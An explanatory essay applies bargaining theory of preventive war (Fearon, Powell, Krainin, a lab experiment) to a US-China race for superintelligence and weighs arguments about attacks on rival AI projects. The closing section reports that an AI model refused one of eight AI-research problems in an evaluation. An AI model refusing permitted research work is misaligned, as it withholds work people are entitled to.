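# Commitment Problems and Preventive War in the Race for Advanced AI

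## Why rivals who both prefer peace may still fight

A commitment problem arises when two states would both gain from a deal, but one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can force it to comply. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain preventive war, in which a state that expects a rival to become much stronger attacks before that happens. Most of their cases concern armies, territory and nuclear weapons. More recently, writers on AI policy have applied the same reasoning to the competition between the United States and China to build AI systems more capable than people. If such systems would make their owner far stronger than everyone else, a state that expects to lose the race might have reason to attack before its rival finishes.

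Wars recur even though they harm both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what could bring two states to war if their leaders were rational and took all of its harms into account. He set aside two familiar answers, that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though both may often be true. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and skip the fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept them from reaching that agreement, not just that a state had something to gain from fighting.

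### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory, that A would have a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and that the winner would take all of it. Suppose also that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value by fighting. A can then expect 60% of the value from a war (70 minus 10), and B can expect 20% (30 minus 10). A prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 60%, and B prefers any that gives it more than 20%, which leaves A less than 80%. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 60% and 80% to war.

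This set of divisions is the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, and its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. As long as fighting costs something, there is a deal that both sides prefer to it. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs even if a war between them would do little damage.

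Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that even a state certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A were sure to win, it could still expect only 90% after paying for the war, so B might keep a tenth of the territory. The result also holds wherever the border runs today. If A now held only half the territory, it would rather fight than accept that. But B would rather give up another tenth, or somewhat more, than fight, so the border would move without a war.

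Fearon's proof needs three modest assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win a war, even if nobody knows it exactly. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have. And the two sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over.

Several popular explanations of war therefore look weaker. A state may have expected to gain more than it would lose by fighting, but that does not explain why it turned down a settlement worth still more. Nor is it enough to say that a rival was growing stronger. A rising state, one whose relative power is about to grow, does not want to be at war while it is weak. It could offer concessions now and promise more for later, and its declining rival could accept them. If the two fight anyway, something must have prevented that bargain.

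### What keeps states from the deal

Fearon offered three explanations: private information that states have reasons to lie about, commitment problems, and stakes that nobody can divide.

Private information is the easiest reason to understand. A state knows things about its own army and willingness to fight that its rival does not. Suppose A believes it has a 70% chance of winning, while B, knowing something about its forces that A does not, puts its own chance at 60%. A will accept no less than 60% of the territory and B no less than 50%, so no division can satisfy both. Sharing information honestly would solve this, but neither side can count on the other to do so, because states exaggerate their strength to get better terms or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds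 at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was better than they thought, and explaining how it meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

Another possible explanation for war is that the stakes cannot be divided, which Fearon thought logically sound but unconvincing in practice. In 1870, for example, the immediate quarrel between France and Prussia was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be shared. But Fearon argued that states can usually get around this problem by adding money to the deal, bringing in other issues or drawing lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

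Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the lottery idea further and concluded that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. If A and B instead drew lots with the same odds as in a war, 70% for A and 30% for B, they would avoid those losses, so both prefer the draw. But the loser can reject the result and fight anyway, so the obstacle to peace is that the two sides cannot bind themselves to accept the result.

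The remaining explanation is a commitment problem. Both sides know the odds of winning, the losses war would bring and each other's motives, and both can see a peaceful deal they would prefer to war. The deal still fails because one of them would have reason to break it later. If two states know everything relevant, private information cannot cause a war between them, and if Powell is right about indivisible stakes, only the inability to commit can. Slantchev adds another possibility, which he calls costly peace: if two states must arm forever to deter each other, a war that removes the threat may use fewer resources. But they need the arms only because neither can bind itself not to attack, so costly peace is also a commitment problem.

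Ignorance still matters in real wars, but Powell argues that it cannot fully explain them. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and after years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Britain in 1939 is even harder for the information theory to explain. British leaders became more willing to fight Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted, whereas in the standard models a state that learns the least its rival will accept always prefers conceding that to fighting. Such cases are evidence against private information as a complete explanation, but they do not prove that commitment problems explain the rest. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell calls the turn towards commitment problems a research "bet" based on limited evidence.

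### Anarchy and the peace a declining state fears

Scholars of international relations say that states live in anarchy, meaning that nobody stands above them with the power to make them keep their promises. Companies can ask a court to enforce a contract, but states that sign a treaty have to enforce it themselves, with whatever help they can find. A state can therefore rely on another's promise only if it expects the other to still want to keep it when the time comes.

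States keep many promises, often because they want the other side to cooperate again later. This incentive works well enough for trade, but badly when one side could use force to settle the matter permanently. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers a quiet life to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of losing future cooperation would not deter such an attack, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out.

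Now suppose power is shifting from A to B. A would win a war today with a probability of 70%, but B is growing quickly, and next year A's chance will be only 20%. With the same costs as before, next year's bargaining range gives A between 10% and 30% of the territory. B may promise today to leave A its present 65% forever, and may well mean it. But next year B could expect 70% from a war, after costs, and only 35% from keeping its promise. A can foresee this, and a war now might settle the question while A is still ahead. Whether A attacks depends on how large the shift is compared with the costs of war, and this condition can be stated exactly in mathematical form.

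A can lose without a war if B grows strong enough to make demands that A would rather grant than resist. In Fearon's words, the declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept". His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia. On his reading, the war was about the leverage that control of so much oil would have given Iraq.

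German leaders had the same fear in 1914 as they watched Russia's army grow. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, but it could still have pushed much harder in the Balkans, where Austrian leaders feared for the survival of their empire. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and Fearon thinks it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that this logic alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk that it would not.

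Proof of a rival's peaceful intentions therefore does not remove the motive for preventive war. Even if A knew for certain that B would never start a war, A would still face B's demands next year and be too weak to refuse them. Slantchev calls arguments about whether the rival will fight tomorrow "beside the point". To remove the motive, B would also have to convince A that it would not use its new strength in bargaining, which is a much larger promise.

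Intentions still matter. In *Preventive War*, Levy writes that a declining state's fears include lost leverage, rising demands, and the risk of a later war on worse terms. He also expects preventive action to be more likely when a state believes that its rival will exploit its new position. Fearon agrees that uncertainty about motives matters in practice, but argues that the commitment problem would remain without it.

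### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It may be a single raid, such as Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, or a full-scale preventive war. In a preemptive attack, a state believes its rival is about to strike and attacks first to gain the advantage. A state that attacks preventively could have peace today but chooses war because of what it expects in later years.

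The advantage of striking first can also shrink the bargaining range. Suppose that A would win with a probability of 85% if it attacked first, but only 55% if B attacked first. A would refrain from attacking only if it had at least 75% of the territory, and B only if it had at least 35%, which adds up to 110%. Both would still prefer many of the possible splits to war, but under any split at least one of them would do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has occurred. He finds no leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when many of them believed strongly in attacking first. He thinks it more likely that such advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

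Powell traces both preemptive and preventive attacks to a large, rapid shift in power, meaning a change in what each side could expect to win by fighting. The shift comes from the rival's first blow in the preemptive case, and from whatever is making the rival stronger in the preventive case. The motives can also mix. Levy notes that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that Russia would take the blame. By this distinction, an attack meant to stop a rival from finishing a powerful AI system is preventive, even if the attacker calls it preemptive.

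### The race for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The main competitors are the United States, with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, with developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Companies do most of the development, but the fear of preventive war is about their governments, which could use the resulting systems militarily and order an attack on the other side's data centers.

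Some observers expect the shift in power to be sudden because AI can help build better AI. A country whose systems did most of its AI research might turn a lead of months into one that its rival could not close. It might then invent new weapons, outgrow every other economy, or even find a way to disable a rival's secure second strike, the nuclear forces that can still retaliate after an enemy's best first attack. The result would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Levy separates gradual changes in power from sudden steps, including those that come from technological breakthroughs, and a decisive strategic advantage would be a very large step.

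A decisive strategic advantage would also make the commitment problem unusually severe. A state that breaks a treaty today risks sanctions, hostile alliances and retaliation, which makes its promises somewhat credible. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from these, so its rivals could not rely on anything it had signed beforehand.

Uncertainty may instead favor peace. Nobody knows how large the shift in power would be, and Slantchev observes that a declining state may risk staying at peace if it thinks the decline could be mild. But uncertainty also brings back the problem of private information. Satellites can photograph a data center but cannot show how capable the AI inside it is.

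Writers disagree about whether the expectation of a decisive advantage makes preventive attack rational. Some think it does. Others, including Fearon himself, writing about AGI in 2025, doubt that AI would overturn nuclear deterrence. If it didn't, the shift in power would be much smaller than the argument requires. Still others accept that leaders might fear such a shift but think they would rarely attack because of it.

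## How large a shift in power no promise can cover

A rising state can concede at most everything in dispute now, and its promises about the future are credible only if keeping them will be at least as good for it as fighting once it is strong. If the largest possible concession and the largest credible promise are together worth less to the declining state than what it expects from a war today, it will fight no matter what its rival offers.

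### The two-period case

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the yearly income from a province. They can divide it peacefully each time, but if they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. A, the declining state, would win a war today with probability p<sub>H</sub> and a war tomorrow with the lower probability p<sub>L</sub>. Fighting costs c<sub>A</sub> for A and c<sub>B</sub> for B.

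A victory today would bring A the prize in both periods, so A can expect 2p<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>A</sub> from a war now.

To find what peace is worth to A, start with the second period. B could then expect 1 − p<sub>L</sub> − c<sub>B</sub> from a war and will not settle for less, which leaves at most p<sub>L</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> for A. In the first period B can give A the whole prize, worth 1, but nothing beyond that. The best peace that A can count on is therefore worth 1 + p<sub>L</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. A fights if war is worth more than this, which after rearranging means:

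2p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub> > 1 + c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

The left side counts p<sub>H</sub> twice because winning today settles both periods, and subtracts p<sub>L</sub> because A would still have that chance of winning if it waited. The 1 on the right is today's prize, the most B can concede today. A's costs make war less attractive to A. B's costs matter because the more B would lose in a war tomorrow, the more it would concede to A to avoid one.

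Let p<sub>H</sub> be 0.7, p<sub>L</sub> be 0.1 and each side's costs be 0.1. War gives A 1.3 (1.4 minus 0.1), while the best credible peace gives it 1.2 (1 plus 0.1 plus 0.1). A therefore attacks even if B offers it everything today.

Yet peace would leave them 2 to share over the two periods, and a split of 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B would be better for both than a war today, from which B can expect only 0.5. But A can receive no more than 1 in the first period, so B would have to hand over another 0.4 in the second and keep 0.6. By then B could get 0.8 by fighting, so it would break the deal.

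If war costs each side 0.2 instead, war is worth only 1.2 to A, while the best credible peace is worth 1.3. B can promise A the whole prize today and 0.3 of it tomorrow, and B will have no reason to break that promise later.

This assumes that A can get the best terms B would accept in the second period. If B could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer A nothing, because A would expect to lose more by fighting than it could win. Peace would then be worth only 1 to A, and A would attack even at costs of 0.2. The inequality is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary. Even when it fails and a workable deal exists, A may not trust B to offer it.

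A large shift in power does not by itself give A a reason to attack. If B were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, p<sub>L</sub> would be close to zero, but if war cost each side 0.1 and B conceded all it credibly could, A would attack only if its chance of winning today were above 60%. In this model, a state that fears the future but would probably lose now has no reason to fight, although a longer future weakens that conclusion considerably.

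### Patience and costs over an endless horizon

Now suppose the dispute continues forever. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. With d = 0.9, a prize of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. Owning the prize forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10. A's chance of winning falls from p<sub>H</sub> to p<sub>L</sub> after the first period and stays there.

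A can expect p<sub>H</sub>/(1 − d) − c<sub>A</sub> from a war today. From the next period on, B could get (1 − p<sub>L</sub>)/(1 − d) − c<sub>B</sub> by fighting, which leaves A at most p<sub>L</sub>/(1 − d) + c<sub>B</sub>. A discounts that sum by d and adds today's whole prize to find the value of the best credible peace. Comparing the two and multiplying through by 1 − d gives the condition for war:

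p<sub>H</sub> − d·p<sub>L</sub> > (1 − d)(1 + c<sub>A</sub> + d·c<sub>B</sub>)

If d = 0.9, p<sub>H</sub> = 0.6, p<sub>L</sub> = 0.1 and war costs each side 1, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.29, so A fights. War is worth 5 to A, and the best peaceful deal is worth only 2.8. If war instead costs each side 3, the right side rises to 0.67 and a peaceful deal becomes possible. War is then worth 3 to A, while peace can be worth as much as 4.6. With these values of d, p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>L</sub>, a peaceful deal becomes possible when war costs each side about 2.2, more than a fifth of the prize's value.

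Patience makes A more willing to attack, because B can make only one full concession before power shifts, and one year's prize matters less to a state that cares about all the later years. With d = 0.5 and costs of 1 each, the same drop in A's chances would not justify an attack, because war would be worth 0.2 to A and peace up to 1.6. Patience also lowers the chance of winning that A needs today for an attack to be worthwhile. If p<sub>L</sub> were zero and d were 0.9, with costs of 1 each, A would attack with any chance above 29%.

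The prospect of future gains helps states keep ordinary promises, but here it works against peace because a victory would settle who gets those gains. The speed of the shift matters for a similar reason. A period in the model is the time B has to compensate A before power moves, and the shorter it is, the closer d is to 1.

Part of this effect comes from holding costs fixed while the prize grows. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the prize five times as valuable, so a cost of 1 matters much less. Powell avoids this by assuming that war destroys a fixed share of the prize, here written s. For very patient states, the condition for war then becomes:

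(p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>)(1 − s) > s

If A's chance of winning will drop from 60% to 10%, A fights only if war would destroy less than a third of the prize. Even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify a war that destroyed more than half of it. The prospect of a highly destructive war therefore favors peace however patient the two sides are, which is why much of the argument about AI depends on whether nuclear retaliation would remain possible.

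### Preventive war in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a variant of the two-period model on university students in Nanjing. In each round, a rising and a declining player divided 10 tokens in the first stage and another 10 in the second. The rising player made both offers, and only the declining player could choose to fight. If they fought, the winner took all 20 tokens, including any already divided, and each player paid 5 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second.

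Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (80% of 20, minus 5). Peace should have been worth 10 at most. A declining player who had accepted all 10 tokens in the first stage would lose by fighting in the second, so the rising player had no reason to offer any more. War was therefore the rational choice. In other versions of the game the experimenters changed one feature at a time:

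| Version of the game | Value of fighting at once, in tokens | Prediction | Rounds with preventive war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% |
| Players exchange messages first | 11 | War | 28.9% |
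| Same pair plays all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |

A smaller shift, a binding promise and higher costs each made war less common, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts war in every round on one side of the threshold and in none on the other, and the results showed no such sharp divide. Players whose power was set to decline often kept the peace when fighting would have paid more on average, perhaps because they preferred a guaranteed 10 tokens to a gamble worth an average of 11. They also fought in many rounds where peace would have paid more.

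Rising players behaved much as the theory assumes. In the baseline game they gave up all 10 tokens in the first stage more than half the time, then offered less than half a token on average once they were strong. They could also make a nonbinding announcement of their second offer in advance, but this had no measurable effect on whether their rivals fought.

The result for messages is harder to reconcile with the theory. War was less common when players could chat freely, with nothing they said being enforceable, than when the rising player could make a binding promise. Many pairs used the chat to agree on an equal split of the 20 tokens. When rising players could bind themselves, in 42% of rounds they offered less than the 11 tokens their rival could expect from fighting. The players were students risking small sums, so the exact rates are weak evidence about governments, but the experiment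 is better evidence about which conditions make preventive war more or less likely.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested the claim about patience with a bargaining game that had no fixed end, and found that preventive wars were more common when the future counted for more. The finding that playing the same partner for 20 rounds reduced war need not conflict with this. Each of those rounds was a complete crisis with its own prize, so a player who fought in one still had to face the same partner in the next, whereas in the theory a victory settles all later periods.

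### One mechanism behind three routes to war

Powell showed that preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over sources of military power all involve the same problem. Two parties share a stream of benefits, and neither can commit to how they will divide it later. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, but fighting destroys part of the benefits. The amount each could lock in also changes over time.

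Let V be the value of the whole stream, and let M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub> be what A and B could each expect from fighting. Bargaining must break down if:

d·M<sub>B</sub>(tomorrow) − M<sub>B</sub>(today) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(today) + M<sub>B</sub>(today)]

The left side is the rising state's gain in power from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each state receives what it could get by fighting today. In the endless-horizon example with costs of 1 each, B could get 3 from a war now and 8 from a war next year, which is worth 7.2 today. B's power therefore rises by 4.2. The surplus is only 10 − (5 + 3), or 2, so they fight. With costs of 3 each, B's power rises by 4.4, but the surplus is 6, which is large enough to make a deal possible.

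First-strike advantages fit the same pattern, since a state that holds back shifts power to its rival. Suppose striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If both sides are very patient, a division of the prize can keep both from attacking only if war would destroy at least 23% of it.

The third route involves concessions that make the other side stronger. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. Fearon found that if power changes smoothly with territory, a state will make small concessions of this kind even though each leads to further demands. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that its rival is as willing to accept as to fight, and gets what it wants without a war.

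War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass or a river line. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size could lead to war if the states were patient enough. Since most borders have a hill or a river, that would make war very easy to explain. Powell found that the result depends partly on who makes the offers and on how the model treats costs. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and the state under pressure makes the offers, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points ensures war. All of these models take the link between a concession and power as given. The problem changes if the rivals can bargain over whether the shift happens.

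Powell also applies the idea within a state. A government may reject a settlement that is good for its country if winning a war would improve its own chances of staying in office. Its domestic opponents could in principle promise it a share of the gains from peace, but once in power they would have no reason to keep that promise. The general condition fits this case only roughly, but the case does show that two countries may go to war when neither would if it acted as a single decision-maker.

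A state can go to war to escape a costly peace even when power isn't shifting, and Powell treats this as a separate mechanism. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of indefinitely keeping a force large enough to deter the Soviet Union. He feared that this cost "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

### Slow shifts and delayed wars

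Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it identifies shifts that are both large and rapid. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, allowed the shift to continue over any number of periods and found a condition that predicts war in more cases, because a slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough.

Suppose that A's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points a year for ten years, from 60% to 10%. Let d be 0.99, so that the whole prize is worth 100, and let war cost each side 10. Powell's condition is never met, since B's power rises by less than 5 in the first year, the surplus from peace is 20, and no later year comes closer. But a war today is worth 50 to A. If B gave A everything the prize yields each year for ten years, A would gain a little under 10 in today's terms, and the most it could count on afterwards would add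 about 18. The total of about 28 is less than A could get from war, so the two states cannot stay at peace through the whole decline, even though the surplus is enough to cover A's loss in any one year.

Gradual progress in AI would therefore not by itself remove the motive for a preventive attack. That motive depends on the total shift in power a state expects, the losses war would bring, and how patient the state is.

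Krainin also finds that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. In the earlier case with d = 0.9 and costs of 1 each, suppose instead that A's chance of winning stays at 60% next year and falls to 10% the year after. A war now would be worth 5 to A and 3 to B. If B gives A 0.6 of this year's prize and they fight next year instead, A can expect 5.1 and B 3.1. Both gain by putting off the costs of war, but next year no deal will be able to prevent the war. Years of calm between two rivals are therefore weak evidence that neither fears a coming shift in power.

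These results bring the bargaining model closer to power transition theory, older work on long-term changes in the relative strength of states. They also make the model harder to test. If a shift can cause war slowly or after a delay, an observer who sees a growing rival and no war cannot easily tell whether the model has failed or the war has yet to come.

### How such wars end

In the conditions above, war is a single gamble that leaves one side with everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that most wars do not end this way. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory. If two states fought because neither could trust the other's promises, but later made peace while both could still fight, something must have made those promises more credible, and the standard model does not explain what it was.

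They argue that the destruction war causes can itself make a lasting agreement possible. They treat war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. Power shifts because a state that attacks by surprise, just after its rival has stopped fighting, gains a temporary advantage. As the war uses up both sides' resources, there is less to win by such an attack, and eventually an agreement can hold.

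In the numerical example, each side starts with 30 units of resources, and the disputed prize is worth 12. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of making one side collapse. If neither collapses, they fight twelve battles and then make peace.

They cannot settle sooner because neither can threaten enough punishment for a surprise attack. In the first five periods, even a fight to exhaustion would not deter one. From the sixth period on it would, but neither side would believe the threat, because both know they would rather settle at the next opportunity. By the thirteenth period, the stakes are smaller and a surprise attack would lead to seven battles before the next chance to settle, which is enough to deter it.

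By then the two sides have 48 units left between them, or 24 each if they divide them equally. Either side could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the start. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that rational states can lose far more in a war than the original prize was worth, even when both know how the war is likely to go.

The example does less to explain why so many wars end in settlements. With an 18% chance of collapse in each battle, a war has only about a 9% chance of lasting twelve battles without one, so most such wars would end in total victory. Other numbers could make settlement more common, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev do not fit the model to actual wars.

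It is also unclear how far their answer applies when a rival is growing stronger, since exhausting both sides would not necessarily stop that growth. Fighting could instead solve the problem without total victory, by destroying whatever was about to make the rival stronger. The declining state would then be safe only until the rival rebuilt it.

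## The view that a race to superintelligence makes preventive attack rational

Several writers think that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would cause a shift in power too large for any promise to cover. Their argument has five premises:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
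2. Its lead could open within months, before others could catch up or find a defense.
3. Nothing it had promised beforehand would bind it afterwards, because nobody could punish it for breaking its word.
4. A rival that let it finish would keep its sovereignty only as long as the winner allowed.
5. An attack might stop the project in time, and even a real risk of nuclear war could look better than permanent submission.

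If all five are true, a state that expects to lose the race has reason to attack while it still can. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt 2024) gave an early version of the argument. A state that used AI to automate its research might get so far ahead that nobody could retaliate against it, and the state behind might see no better option than to start a war before that happened. Cotton-Barratt also argues that if new technology favored attackers, even the leader might strike to keep a rival from developing something dangerous.

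In the bargaining model, a rival's decisive strategic advantage would reduce the declining state's chance of winning a later war to almost zero. Even so, a very patient state with a 50% chance of winning today would fight only if war destroyed less than a third of the prize. An all-out nuclear war would surely destroy more than that. The argument for preventive attack therefore depends on whether the attack could stay limited.

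### Why racing would invite an attack

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They take two assumptions from people who want to race and work out what else follows, without trying to prove that superintelligence would be decisive.

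This view assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, military capability would have to increase suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the new system would have to undermine nuclear retaliation. The view also assumes that states act rationally, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. The United States would have no urgent reason to race without these assumptions, but they also give China as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

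Some Americans have given China further reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

An attack that brought full-scale nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China as letting the United States finish building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. China would only have to destroy enough to erase the American lead, and would be betting that the United States would not escalate. They think the option of a non-nuclear strike might make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. The attack would also have to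 come before the system was finished, because China could no longer deter the United States afterwards if superintelligence were decisive.

They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat.
- The United States might hide how close it was. But its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would probably reveal a project of that size.
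- China might think its own chances of winning were good enough. But the race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. The United States would gain little from the project if Chinese spies could steal the trained model, but China would have more reason to attack if they could not.

This argument is strongest against someone who thinks both governments already understand the stakes. But the United States might race because it expects China to understand them only later, and it might finish before then. China might also know about the project and still misjudge how much time is left.

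Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could agree not to race. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The game leaves out the option of attacking, so it may explain why two states would agree not to start a race, but not what the losing state would do once one was under way.

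### How much nuclear risk a state might accept

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney (2025) applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave other countries dependent on its "goodwill".

In Delaney's account, other countries would attack the country leading the race only because it could not guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the new wealth. If it could, they would much rather accept its superintelligence than risk a nuclear war.

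His estimate greatly affects how much risk a state should accept. If its leaders consider foreign domination and nuclear war equally bad, and an attack would certainly stop the rival's project, they should attack only if the chance of causing a nuclear war is lower than the chance of being dominated if they wait. If the rival has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and would then have a 50% chance of using it to dominate them, the chance of domination is 25%, so the risk of nuclear war from attacking must be below 25%.

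One reader who had looked into the question replied to Delaney that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%, because reliably defeating a rival's nuclear forces would be hard. With that figure, the acceptable risk falls below 5%. The acceptable risk also falls if the attack might fail. In the first case, an attack with only an even chance of stopping the project would justify at most a 14% risk of nuclear war. Leaders who thought nuclear war was worse than domination would accept even less risk.

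### A point of no return that seems near

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is more concerned with timing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he describes a war that he calls preemptive, though it would be preventive in the sense used here. A state might attack because it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent or gain an unstoppable cyberweapon. It might also fear that AI would speed up the rival's economic growth so much that the balance of power would shift anyway.

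The United States and the Soviet Union had years to learn to live with each other's nuclear weapons. They developed ideas such as mutually assured destruction, invested in diplomacy and set up contacts between their armed forces. Brundage argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as he says it regularly does for companies. Leaders could therefore have, or believe they had, very little time before a point of no return, and they might feel that they had to strike first even with incomplete information.

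Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding by the end of 2025, but that prediction was too early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

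Another of Brundage's claims weakens the case for a preventive attack. He thinks AI companies cannot yet keep foreign governments from stealing their work, so other states would stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. If so, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. But a frightened government might not know that. The volume's editors, summarizing a chapter by Karl Mueller, point out that the fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

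### How likely these writers think an attack is

None of these writers gives a probability of war. Katzke and Futerman say that a race would carry a "significant risk" of great-power conflict, but only under assumptions they do not defend. Delaney concludes that war over AI is "more likely than I previously thought". Brundage expects some kind of AI crisis if competition continues unchecked, but preventive war is only one of four kinds he describes. The others are a war between automated systems that escalates too fast for people to stop, a catastrophic attack by terrorists or other private groups, and a loss of control over AI. He thinks governments can still avoid all four by agreeing on safety and security standards and checking that others follow them.

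Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule or AI with the wrong goals is the greatest danger from AI, and has little confidence in any particular estimate.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful at first. They say that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's program. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better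 AI systems at an ever faster pace.

The disagreement is partly about timing. A government that sees no reason to attack today might change its mind if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, assumes that governments would recognize the danger in time.

### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

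By late 2026 AI was helping to build its successors, and researchers had begun to measure how much. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and learn from the results on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each system proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single advanced chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

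The main measure was how much computing a system needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing and an AI system needed 10, the system was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though it refused to work on one of the eight problems. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, including pay. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

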